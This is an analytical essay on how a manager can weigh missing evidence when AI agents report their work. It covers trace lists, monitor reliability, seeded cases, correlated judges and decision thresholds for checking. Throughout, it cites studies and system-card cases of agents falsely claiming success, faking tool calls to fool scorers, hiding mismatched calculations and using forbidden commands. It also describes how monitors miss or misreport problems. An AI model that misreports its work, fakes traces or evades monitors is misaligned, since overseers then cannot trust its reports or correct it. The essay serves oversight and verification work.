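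A record of successful steps cannot replace this check, because an agent controlling a robot can carry out every movement correctly and still leave the object in the wrong place. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tested such agents, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of success. In one comparison, telling the agent about each failed action lowered this share only from 87.5% to 81.2%. The evidence of failure was often available to the agents. Another model that saw only the final images they had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

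*Veritas* therefore bases its verdict on the final state wherever it can, and a convincing transcript can't overturn that verdict. *SCOUT* adds that a checker shouldn't fail an agent for lack of proof that it acted if the required result is there.

Those rules suit a question about results, but they would be wrong for a question about what the agent did. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that was told to find invented references in a bibliography by looking up each entry in several databases. Its lookups failed or gave only uncertain matches, and it picked out three references partly because their identification numbers looked fake. It passed all nine tests. If it had reported "I verified every entry in the databases", the correct finding would have been that there was no evidence for this claim.

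Bühler and colleagues record agents' activity at the level of the operating system, including every program started, file opened and server contacted. An agent's transcript may show only that it ran a script, while this record also shows what the script did. For the billing repair, the record would reveal a test run even if it happened inside a script with another name, so the manager could use a higher d.

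### Agents that learn the list

If agents know which traces an overseer looks for, they may learn to produce the traces without doing the work. Developers could accidentally teach them to do this by rewarding them whenever the listed traces appear. The stray probability would then rise, and a found trace would lose most of its value as evidence. Some agents that METR investigated had already faked tool calls to fool a scorer.

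This is another reason to choose traces that the agent can't simply write. The manager can also make a test run harder to fake by having one of the tests print a random number fetched from a company server. An agent that skipped the suite would have to fetch the number separately, and the server would log that too.

Another option is to keep part of the list private. This works for traces that a real test run leaves automatically, such as pytest's cache, but not for anything the agent produces only on request, because honest agents would leave that out too.

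Neither measure is permanent, so the manager needs to recheck f periodically. One way is to give agents a project whose tests can't start and count how many still leave the listed traces. If that number grows, the manager should remove those traces from the list.

### Open-ended tasks

Someone who asks an agent to "make the billing system more reliable" can't predict what it will do. Bühler and colleagues recognise that agents can often solve a task in several acceptable ways, so their system scores how closely an agent followed its instructions and leaves a developer to interpret the score.

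The manager can wait to write the list until the agent has reported what it did, as long as the list is written before the search. A report such as "I added a retry to the payment step and tested it with a simulated outage" is specific enough for the manager to list the traces to expect. Where an agent could have done something in several ways, the list can accept traces of any of them. For example, any command that would start the test suite counts.

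The record has to exist beforehand. If nobody logged network traffic, listing it as an expected trace is useless. For open-ended work, the manager should therefore keep general records, such as full transcripts, and decide later which parts to search.

Searches will still turn up gaps that nobody predicted. For example, the colleague might notice that the agent never opened the payment settings. Such a gap can be worth following up, but the colleague can't tell how strongly it counts against the claim without knowing how often it occurs in sessions where agents did the work properly. If half of those sessions have the same gap, it can at most double the odds that the claim is false.

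### Cost and privacy

Records take up storage and slow down software, though some of these effects are small. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, and each receipt took up 467 bytes. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference in how long agents took with and without their monitoring. The time people spend reading the records is likely to be a bigger burden, but a short trace list reduces it because they know where to look.

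Privacy is a harder problem. A complete transcript of the billing repair may contain customers' names and card numbers, and a record of every file opened can reveal a lot about the person whose computer the agent used. Figuera's receipts, which only the agent's owner can decrypt, contain hashes instead of the inputs and outputs. But anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same authorisation. Hashes also limit what the owner can check, since a hash can confirm that a certain file was involved only if someone still has the file.

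A trace list can help a company record less. If the only question is whether the tests ran, the company could keep the command, the counts and the exit code, and delete everything else after a few days. The list should then include the deletion date, because d for the deleted material falls to zero on that day. A company may have good reasons not to keep a record, but its managers then can't count the missing trace as evidence against the agent.

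## Monitors that report nothing, and alarms without support

Suppose the billing company runs a monitor over its agents' sessions, and at the end of the week the monitor reports, "1,000 sessions checked, no problems found." There may have been no problems, or the monitor may have missed some, stopped running on Tuesday, or sent its alarms to an inbox that nobody reads.

A monitor's search for problems leaves traces even when there are no problems to find, so the manager can write a trace list for it, just as for an agent's test run.

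### What a working search leaves behind

| Trace | What it helps to rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the sessions examined, and how much of each | The monitor skipped some of the work | It read the sessions but understood them badly |
| Heartbeats throughout the week | The monitor was switched off | It was running but received no sessions |
| Known problems that it caught | It can't recognise such problems | Real problems are harder to recognise |
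| Some false alarms | The monitor or its alarm channel was dead | It raises alarms more or less at random |

The list of what the monitor examined has to include how thoroughly it examined each item. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a review of the model's behaviour during training, which found "no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals". Software summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, and Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full. Even if those 400 were a random sample and the readers missed nothing, finding no cases would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75%, or roughly 11,000 of the 1.5 million episodes.

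The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the summaries. Together, they can be likely to reveal a behaviour even if each one usually misses it. If 15 episodes showed the behaviour and each summary had a 20% chance of mentioning it, at least one would mention it 96% of the time. But that assumes the summaries fail independently. If the summarising model classified the behaviour as normal, all 15 summaries might omit it.

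A monitor can also miss failures if it reads only the end of a session. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined agents' work step by step and found that the last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs.

A report of "no problems" may come from a crash. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of the multi-agent system Magentic-One. In 26, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A monitor's harness could similarly print "no problems found" when its model never replied. A receipt of the kind Basu proposes would reveal whether a search took place, but not whether it covered the right sessions.

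### A week without false alarms

Most monitors occasionally raise an alarm over harmless work, and these false alarms are evidence that the monitor is working. Suppose a monitor has flagged 0.5% of harmless sessions in past weeks. In 1,000 harmless sessions, it should raise about five false alarms, and the chance that it raises none is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. A monitor that isn't working never raises any, so complete silence is about 150 times as likely from a monitor that isn't working as from one that is.

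The manager still needs a starting probability that the monitor has broken down. If it breaks down in one week out of 100, the silence raises the probability of a breakdown from 1% to about 60%. Silence over fewer sessions is weaker evidence. After only 100 harmless sessions, a working monitor would be silent 61% of the time, so silence would be less than twice as likely from a broken monitor as from a working one.

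The monitor may also be reporting nothing for a reason other than a breakdown. Someone may have raised the threshold (the suspicion score at which the monitor raises an alarm), or the alarms may have been lost on their way to the manager. The table uses illustrative starting probabilities and assumes that the higher threshold would reduce false alarms to 0.1%.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of no alarms in 1,000 sessions | Probability afterwards (rounded) |
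|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor is working as before | 96% | 0.7% | 19% |
| It stopped running | 1% | 100% | 30% |
| Its alarms didn't arrive | 1% | 100% | 30% |
| Someone raised the threshold | 2% | 37% | 22% |

Each of these explanations would leave different traces. If the monitor stopped running, its heartbeats should have stopped too. If its alarms didn't arrive, its log may still list them. If its threshold changed, the change should appear in its settings history, and may have been a deliberate improvement.

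The ratio of 150 to 1 depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 0.2%, a working monitor would be silent about 13.5% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 7 to 1. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. If nearly all of them come from database migrations and the agents did no migrations that week, the manager should expect silence even from a working monitor.

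False alarms also don't show that the monitor can catch anything. A program that flagged one session in 200 at random would produce the expected five false alarms.

### Planting known problems

The manager can estimate what the monitor catches by planting known problems, called seeded cases, among the real work. If the monitor catches 15 of 20 seeded faulty sessions, its capture probability for similar faults is about 0.75. It would then miss a single real fault about 25% of the time, but it would miss all of three such faults only about 1.6% of the time if the misses are independent. "No problems found" is therefore much stronger evidence against repeated faults than against a single one.

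The seeded cases should go through every step, from the place where the harness stores sessions to the person who receives the alarms. If an engineer feeds them straight into the monitor and reads the result on the same screen, the test won't show whether real alarms are getting lost. The manager should also spread the cases over the week, since catching one on Monday is little evidence that the monitoring works on Thursday.

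Seeded cases can easily be too obvious. Anthropic gave its models a small code base and a dataset, and planted flaws such as missing values. Claude Opus 5 flagged the problem every time, but Anthropic describes these errors as obvious. In the longer reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents often missed planted defects even when they had touched every file. A manager who applied the capture probability from the first test to these longer reviews would trust "nothing found" far too much.

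The search method can matter just as much. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions in agents' sessions, such as needlessly deleting data, and found that a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of them. Such a search is therefore at most about 1.3 times as likely to find nothing when there was no unsafe action as when there was one.

Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found no sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. It did find attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so the monitoring was running and could detect rare behaviour. But those attempts were visible within single sessions. Deception spread over many sessions might not be, and Anthropic reports this result without an estimate of how often the monitoring would catch it. The result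 is therefore stronger evidence against overtly malicious actions than against long-term deception.

### When an alarm lacks support

An alarm is also a claim, and often more than one. For example, a monitor might report, "The agent deleted last month's invoices to hide a billing error." The alleged deletion and the alleged intention would leave very different traces.

A complete log of file operations should contain the deletion. Suppose 60% of the monitor's alarms about deletions have been right, the log records 98% of deletions, and when no deletion happened, it wrongly shows one 1% of the time. If the colleague finds no entry, the probability that this alarm is false rises from 40% to 97%. The agent must not be able to alter the log, and checking an alarm that the agent deleted the log requires a different record.

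Now suppose the log does show the deletion, so that only the intention is in doubt. Even if the agent intended to hide the error, it may not have said so in its reasoning. Suppose the reasoning contains a sentence about hiding the error in 30% of cases where the agent had this intention and 10% of cases where it didn't. Finding no such sentence then raises a 40% probability that the allegation is false to only 46%. The manager therefore shouldn't count the missing sentence heavily against the monitor, though the monitor's confidence doesn't support the allegation either.

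A model's intentions do sometimes appear in its reasoning. In one session that Anthropic describes, Opus 5 calculated an answer that wasn't among the options, chose one of the options anyway, and presented a calculation that didn't lead to it. In its reasoning, it decided to leave out the figure that would have exposed the mismatch.

In another session, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command it had been told not to use. It argued in its written reasoning that the rule didn't apply. Anthropic then used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and these included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest". Such descriptions could corroborate the claim that the model intended to deceive, but only if they are more common when that intention is present. Researchers would therefore need to know how often the same words appear for honest sessions. The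 transcript itself shows that Opus 5 used the forbidden command.

### How well models find mistakes in agents' work

A missing trace may also mean that the monitor noticed a real problem but described it wrongly. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 records of agents' work in which human annotators marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both the step where each error occurred and its type.

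Newer models have done no better when they read a whole record at once. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's reported errors that matched the annotations on both step and type. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 18.3% on research questions and 5.0% on software tasks, while GPT-5.4 reached 14.6% and 1.4%. When their own framework had GPT-5.4 assess each step separately and added some checks of the whole record, the shares rose to 61.6% and 63.8%.

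Encouragingly, this suggests that dividing up the work can help more than waiting for a better model. The comparison isn't quite even, because a separate model translated the framework's findings into TRAIL's categories, while the other models had to use those categories themselves. A reported error that matches no annotation may still be real, since the annotators may have missed it. But with a match rate of 1.4%, the manager shouldn't assume that the step and error type named in an alarm are right.

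The results for whole records also leave out 22.6% of the software records, which were too long for GPT-5.4 to process. If a monitor in real use could not process some sessions, its report should list them as unexamined, not under "no problems found".

Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best model picked the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, GPT-5.5's score on software runs rose from 21.9% to 48.7%. So if a monitor flags a deletion at step 41 and the colleague checking the alarm finds none there, the colleague should look at the neighbouring steps before concluding that the alarm was fabricated.

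Judging whether a run failed at all is easier, but the models make very different errors. This table shows figures calculated from the published results for two of these models.

| Model and task | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alarm, for failure | Likelihood ratio of no alarm, for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 82% | 55% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 32% | 17% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
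| GPT-5.5, computer use | 98% | about 80% | 1.2 | about 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 92% | about 51% | 1.8 | about 6 |

If 20% of software runs fail, a "no mistake" verdict lowers the probability of failure to 9% when it comes from GPT-5.5, but only to 17% when it comes from Opus 4.6. On computer-use tasks, GPT-5.5 flags nearly every run, so a flag is almost worthless as evidence, but the rare absence of one is informative.

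About half the software runs in this test had failed. Where failures are rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false. If 5% of runs failed, 7% of GPT-5.5's alarms on software would be right.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better. But Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on annotated runs, and it located mistakes more accurately than the much larger models they tested.

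### Ten monitors, one summary

Since single monitors are unreliable, a company might use several and trust them when they agree. This works badly if they all read the same summary of each session.

Suppose the summary mentions a deletion in 80% of sessions that had one and, through a misunderstanding, in 2% of sessions that had none. Each monitor raises an alarm 90% of the time when the summary mentions a deletion, and never otherwise. An alarm from one monitor is 40 times as likely if there was a deletion as if there wasn't (0.80/0.02). If ten monitors all raise the alarm, the ratio is still 40. Their agreement confirms that the summary mentions a deletion, which the manager could have learned by reading it.

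When one monitor reports nothing wrong, others that agree with it add little evidence. One monitor's silence is about 3.5 times as likely without a deletion as with one. Ten silent monitors raise the ratio only to 4.9, because none of them can see a deletion that the summary left out. One monitor that read the file log would add more evidence than the other nine.

Even monitors that read the full material tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

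effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above about 2.6.

When all nine panel members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

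Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, and judging sentences isn't the same as monitoring agents, so the manager shouldn't assume that nine monitors are worth exactly 2.2 votes. But choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. It would be better to measure how often the monitors miss the same seeded cases.

### Claims that agents pass on

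Like a monitor, an agent that coordinates others reports on work it didn't do. If it only repeats what a subagent told it, its report adds no evidence to the subagent's. If 20% of subagents' claims are false and the main agent checks none of them, 20% of the claims it passes on will be false, however carefully it words them. Its silence is also weak evidence, as the earlier database backup example showed.

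Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. The agent had examined the claim, but a record showing only that a check took place would have been misleading.

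Those figures can't show how often agents overlook such evidence, because the sample leaves out runs where the evidence prevented an error. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers haven't yet had people check its work. Still, they judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Such a reviewer would need the original tool results rather than the team's account of them.

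Claude Opus 5 has a related weakness. Smyth and colleagues cite its system card as acknowledging that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The statement comes from another model, Claude Mythos 5, which reviewed a draft of the card's alignment section and based the statement on internal reports and preliminary measurements. Anthropic published the review, called it "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study settings with several agents. The card gives no rate, so the manager can't tell from it how often this happens.

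In a later system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. This may not apply to claims an agent relays from others, since an agent can report its own work accurately and still believe a subagent too readily.

In part of its own review, Mythos 5 reported finding nothing wrong with how the draft represented the internal findings the model had checked. Mythos 5 had access to many of Anthropic's internal discussion channels and could send subagents to search them. To judge how much weight its result deserves, a reader would need to know which findings it checked and whether it read the evidence itself or relied on its subagents' reports.

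## Rejecting a claim, suspending judgement or checking

The manager still has to decide whether to release the billing repair that evening. The manager must weigh both the probability that the agent's claim is false and the harm each possible mistake would do. A 5% chance that nobody ran the tests may be acceptable if the agent changed the colour of a button, but not if the change could corrupt every customer's account.

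There are four possible responses to a claim:

- Accept it, which means relying on it, for instance by releasing the software.
- Check it, by looking for more evidence before deciding.
- Suspend judgement, which means relying neither on the claim nor on its denial, and marking it as unverified.
- Reject it, which means treating it as false, for instance by recording that the agent did not run the tests.

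A manager who is 80% confident in the agent may still hold back the software release, but has no grounds for rejecting the agent's claim and recording that the tests never ran. Suspending judgement makes most sense when no available record could show whether a claim is true. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because the records didn't establish what state the work had been in, even though the agents had already conceded the problem.

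### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that acting on a false report costs the company $500 on average, and that running the test suite again would reliably reveal the problem for $5. If p is the probability that the report is false, releasing the repair unchecked has an expected cost of 500p. Checking costs $5 whether or not the report is true. Checking is therefore cheaper when 500p is more than 5, which means when p is above 1%. In general, a reliable check is worthwhile when:

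p > cost of the check / cost of acting on a false report

Missing corroboration can push p past this threshold even when it is weak evidence. Suppose an agent's reports have been false only 0.8% of the time, and the colleague finds no test command in the main transcript, where the capture probability is only 0.30. That raises p to 1.1%, so the manager should check the claim even though it is almost 99% likely to be true.

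If 20% of reports are false, checking was already worthwhile before the search, because releasing the repair had an expected cost of $100. Running the tests again for $5 remains the best choice whether the search raises p to 26% or to 92.5%. The manager didn't need the transcript for this decision, though it would still help in judging how far to trust the agent.

A check is also worth running only if its result could change the decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies this principle to doctors, who should test a patient only if the result may change the treatment. If a contract obliges the company to release the repair tonight regardless of the test results, running the tests first has no value for that decision.

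More thorough checks take more effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that people find obvious errors easily, then need more demanding methods, such as repeating the work independently or consulting an expert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the supply of human judgement doesn't grow when agents produce more code. If 40 reports arrive and the colleague has time to check ten, the manager should choose those where a check prevents the largest expected loss for the time it takes.

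A false claim found late also takes time to deal with. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes.

### Unreliable checks and irreversible actions

Suppose that holding back the release wastes $100 if the report is true. If no check is available, the expected cost is 500p for releasing the repair and 100(1 − p) for holding it back. These are equal when p is one in six, so the manager should hold back the release if the report is more than about 17% likely to be false, even if it is probably true.

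Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews estimates of how probable tuberculosis has to be before treatment is the better choice. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put this threshold at about 2–3%, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. This may be because physicians feel worse about harming a patient through treatment than about letting the disease do harm. A manager who sets a threshold by instinct may be similarly far from the calculated one.

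The threshold also varied with the severity of the patient's condition. In one study of patients with HIV, doctors' choices implied a threshold of 79.6% for stable hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, and 3.4% for unstable ones.

Most checks are imperfect, especially when agents check their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) recreated the first complete solutions that ten agents had produced for command-line tasks. They graded each solution with the official tests and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks. Those checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the right ones. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, partly because most of the first solutions were wrong.

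The table shows what the manager should do with a check that performs as well as these did, assuming the check costs $5 and the manager follows its result.

| Available check | Release unchecked if p is | Check if p is | Hold back unchecked if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | below 1% | 1% to 95% | above 95% |
| Catches 61% of false reports and wrongly flags 10% of true ones | below 4.8% | 4.8% to 30% | above 30% |
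| None | below 16.7% | – | above 16.7% |

An unreliable check is worth using over a much narrower range of p. When p is low, its false alarms do more harm than the check prevents, and when p is high, it would still let too many false reports through.

The range also depends on how much is at stake. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saved a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably post printed documents there without asking. It should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and shouldn't send the item if it can't.

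Wang and colleagues prove that, as the loss from a mistake grows, the best choice can move from acting to checking and then to declining without a check. With a 20% chance of a false report and the unreliable check above, the manager should release the repair if a false report would cost less than about $107, and check if it would cost between $107 and about $860. Above that, the manager should hold the repair back without checking, because the risk would be too high even after a pass. With a reliable check, checking has no upper limit in this example, so it is better than holding back however large the loss.

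This matters most for actions that nobody can undo. If the release would permanently delete old invoices, a false report might cost $50,000, and a reliable check would be worthwhile once p exceeded 0.01%. If the manager can instead release the repair to twenty customers and reverse it the next morning, the possible loss may be too small to justify a check.

Two unreliable checks can be worthwhile together when neither is worthwhile alone. Suppose a false report would cost $1,500, so the manager should release the repair only if p is below 6.25%. One pass lowers p from 20% to 9.8%, which isn't enough, but a second independent pass lowers it to 4.5%. Running the second check only if the repair passes the first gives a total expected cost of about $70, compared with $80 for holding the repair back. But an agent that runs the same inadequate tests twice will probably miss the same fault twice,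 so the second check should use a different method.

### Brewer's Pragmatic View

Brewer uses the name "Pragmatic View" for the idea that scientists should treat missing evidence as evidence of absence because doing so guides further inquiry, even when they had little chance of finding any evidence. Brewer contrasts it with the Probabilistic View, on which missing evidence is strong evidence of absence only if people would probably have found evidence if the thing existed.

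The main example is Robert Stern's argument about when plate tectonics began. Geologists' estimates range from about four billion years ago to less than one billion. Stern first placed the start in the Neoproterozoic, because blueschist and similar rocks are missing from the record before then, and later argued for an earlier episode as well.

Traces generally become scarcer with age, so Brewer doubts that geologists can ever strongly expect to find evidence from so long ago. If they followed the Probabilistic View to its extreme, they might ignore the absence of early blueschist. Instead, they took it seriously and asked whether erosion had destroyed the rock, a hotter Earth had recycled its crust faster, or early conditions had prevented the rock from forming. Brewer concludes that a hypothesis can be worth advancing even if it is probably false.

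The example doesn't show that geologists had to treat the gap as evidence of absence. The explanations Brewer cites for the missing blueschist date from 1983 to 2015, before the papers by Stern that Brewer discusses. A geologist confident that plate tectonics was already under way has a particularly good reason to ask why there is no blueschist. Stern's arguments also fit the Probabilistic View, as Brewer partly acknowledges, because Stern tries to show that the rocks would have survived if they had formed.

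The value of information can justify a check even when missing corroboration is only weak evidence against a claim. In the billing example, an empty search of the main transcript leaves the claim 26% likely to be false. Releasing the repair then has an expected cost of about $131, while checking costs $5. The manager can therefore order the check while still believing that the agent probably ran the tests.

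This explanation also identifies inquiries that aren't worth making. Nobody has found Russell's teapot either, but searching for it would be expensive and unlikely to change what anyone does. Brewer's view needs a limit like this because people could open a line of inquiry into almost any missing trace.

Brewer says that scientists should act as if the hypothesis supported by the missing evidence were true. That is reasonable advice for choosing what to investigate, but it would be poor for the manager's decision, because acting as if the agent's claim were false would mean holding back the release, at an expected cost of about $74.

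But one part of the Pragmatic View survives this reply. To calculate the value of a check, the manager needs to know what it might reveal. A manager who has never thought of subagents can't estimate the chance that a test run is in a subagent's transcript. The manager may think of that possibility by supposing that the agent's claim is false and asking what else would have to be true. This doesn't require believing that the claim is false. Brewer doesn't want to dismiss the Probabilistic View, and the two views are compatible if the Probabilistic View guides belief and the Pragmatic View helps people think of new explanations.

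### Should an unsupported claim count as false?

People who make claims normally have to support them. *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (Walton, 2008) describes a presumption as a way of reversing this burden. Once both sides accept a presumption, it stands until someone gives a good reason to reject it. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) treats presumption as a status attached to a claim.

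When an agent reports a test run, a manager can fairly expect it to point to the evidence. If it doesn't, the manager can refuse to rely on the claim, but that doesn't show that the claim is false. Similarly, a court that acquits someone for lack of proof hasn't necessarily found evidence of innocence. A sensible default is therefore to treat an unsupported claim as unverified. Walton's survey includes Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that presumptions help people who lack information but have to decide anyway. "Don't release repairs without evidence of testing" is a useful presumption of this kind.

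The burden of proof can also move to the person who doubts the claim. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whom Walton discusses, separates the burden of supporting an initial claim from the burden of replying to contrary evidence. If the agent has pointed to a pytest run with 212 passes, the colleague needs a reason to keep asking for more proof, such as a sign that the agent changed the code after the run.

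Bodlović (2019), in *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance*, imagines two tourists, Smith and Jones, who follow a local's directions. A few minutes later, Jones asks what makes them sure the directions were right. Since both had accepted the directions on reasonable grounds, Jones should give a reason for the doubt, such as that they seem to be walking towards the suburbs.

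Bodlović points out that a presumption like this usually depends on people having enough evidence for it, while one adopted under pressure to decide doesn't have to. An agent's track record could justify the first, stronger kind of presumption about its reports. If the company had checked many similar reports and found 99.8% of them true, it could reasonably accept the next one until someone found a problem, but 80% would be too low for that.

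Treating every unsupported claim as false can be expensive. In the earlier example, when the colleague searched only the main transcripts, he or she found nothing for 560 true reports and 198 false ones. Accepting all 758 would cost $99,000. Holding back all 758 repairs would waste $56,000, and checking them reliably would cost $3,790. At these costs, rejecting all the reports is better than accepting them all, but checking them is far better than either.

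If the company uses an automatic verifier, it can limit how often the verifier rejects true reports. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a method for limiting the probability that a verifier flags a successful run as a failure. At a limit of 5%, a company with 800 successful runs would expect to flag no more than 40 of them. The limit doesn't guarantee that the verifier catches many failures, so the company has to measure how many it catches separately.

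A verifier can also require unnecessary evidence. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that installing a program's dependencies had created a certain file. The file hadn't existed beforehand, the installation had succeeded, and that command normally creates the file. Their detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't confirmed afterwards that the file was there, but the human annotators accepted it.

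If a company penalises agents only for unsupported claims, it may teach them to leave out true ones. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places when one of them, a chart button, didn't have it. The best correction would still report the places the agent had updated and say that the button lacked the tooltip. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error but hide work the agent had done.

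### One false claim and the agent's other claims

If the manager establishes that the agent never ran the tests, the manager has reason to trust the rest of its report less. Of the 162 reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, 100 contained at least two. In the detector test, reports averaged about 5.8 claims, and roughly a fifth of all claims were unfaithful. If the unfaithful claims had been spread at random, about 27% of reports would have contained none. The actual figure was 63%, so the unfaithful claims were concentrated in fewer reports.

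The affected reports had about three unfaithful claims each. If they were of average length, finding one would raise the probability that any other claim in the report was unfaithful from about 20% to roughly 40%. This estimate is rough because it combines two slightly different sets of reports, and the affected ones may have been longer. Still, it suggests the manager should check the other important claims but not assume they are all false.

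Some claims also fail together. If the agent never started pytest, its claims that it started pytest, ran the whole suite and saw 212 passes are all false, but they count as only one failure. Editing two files would leave separate traces, so the manager can check that claim by looking at the files.

Later reports from the same model deserve a smaller adjustment, unless the manager knows little about the model. Suppose the manager's estimate that 20% of its reports are false carries as much weight as n checked reports. In a standard statistical model, one more false report changes the estimate to:

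(0.2n + 1) / (n + 1)

The estimate rises to 33% if n is 5, to 21.6% if n is 50, and to only 20.1% if n is 1,000. The manager should adjust the estimate less if they only suspect that a report is false. If n is 5, an unchecked claim that is 26% likely to be false raises the estimate only to about 21%.

The earlier reports should come from similar work. Overclaiming varied greatly between the scenarios Smyth and colleagues tested, so a false claim about reading 519 documents should lower trust in another long review more than in a short repair. If the developer updates the model, the old reports should carry less weight, which means using a smaller n. Replacing the agent with a more capable model from the same family may not make the reports more reliable, because Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often Claude and GPT models gave misleading reports of incomplete reviews.

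Accusing the agent of deceit requires more evidence, because the manager would need to show that the agent had information contradicting its claim and meant to mislead. A missing test command doesn't show either of these. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported "All clean" after checking its code with a tool called Biome. It had filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked", and the one line left didn't show that the code was free of errors. A later check found a formatting error. The agent may have filtered out the warning without ever reading it.

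Evidence of deceit might include reasoning in which the agent plans to hide a failure, or a command that deletes the relevant log after the agent has read about the failure there. Whether the agent was deceptive or mistaken affects what the manager should do next. If the agent filtered out a warning by mistake, the manager can require it to keep the tool's full output. An agent that deliberately hid the failure might falsify that output too, so the manager should keep the record where the agent can't change it.
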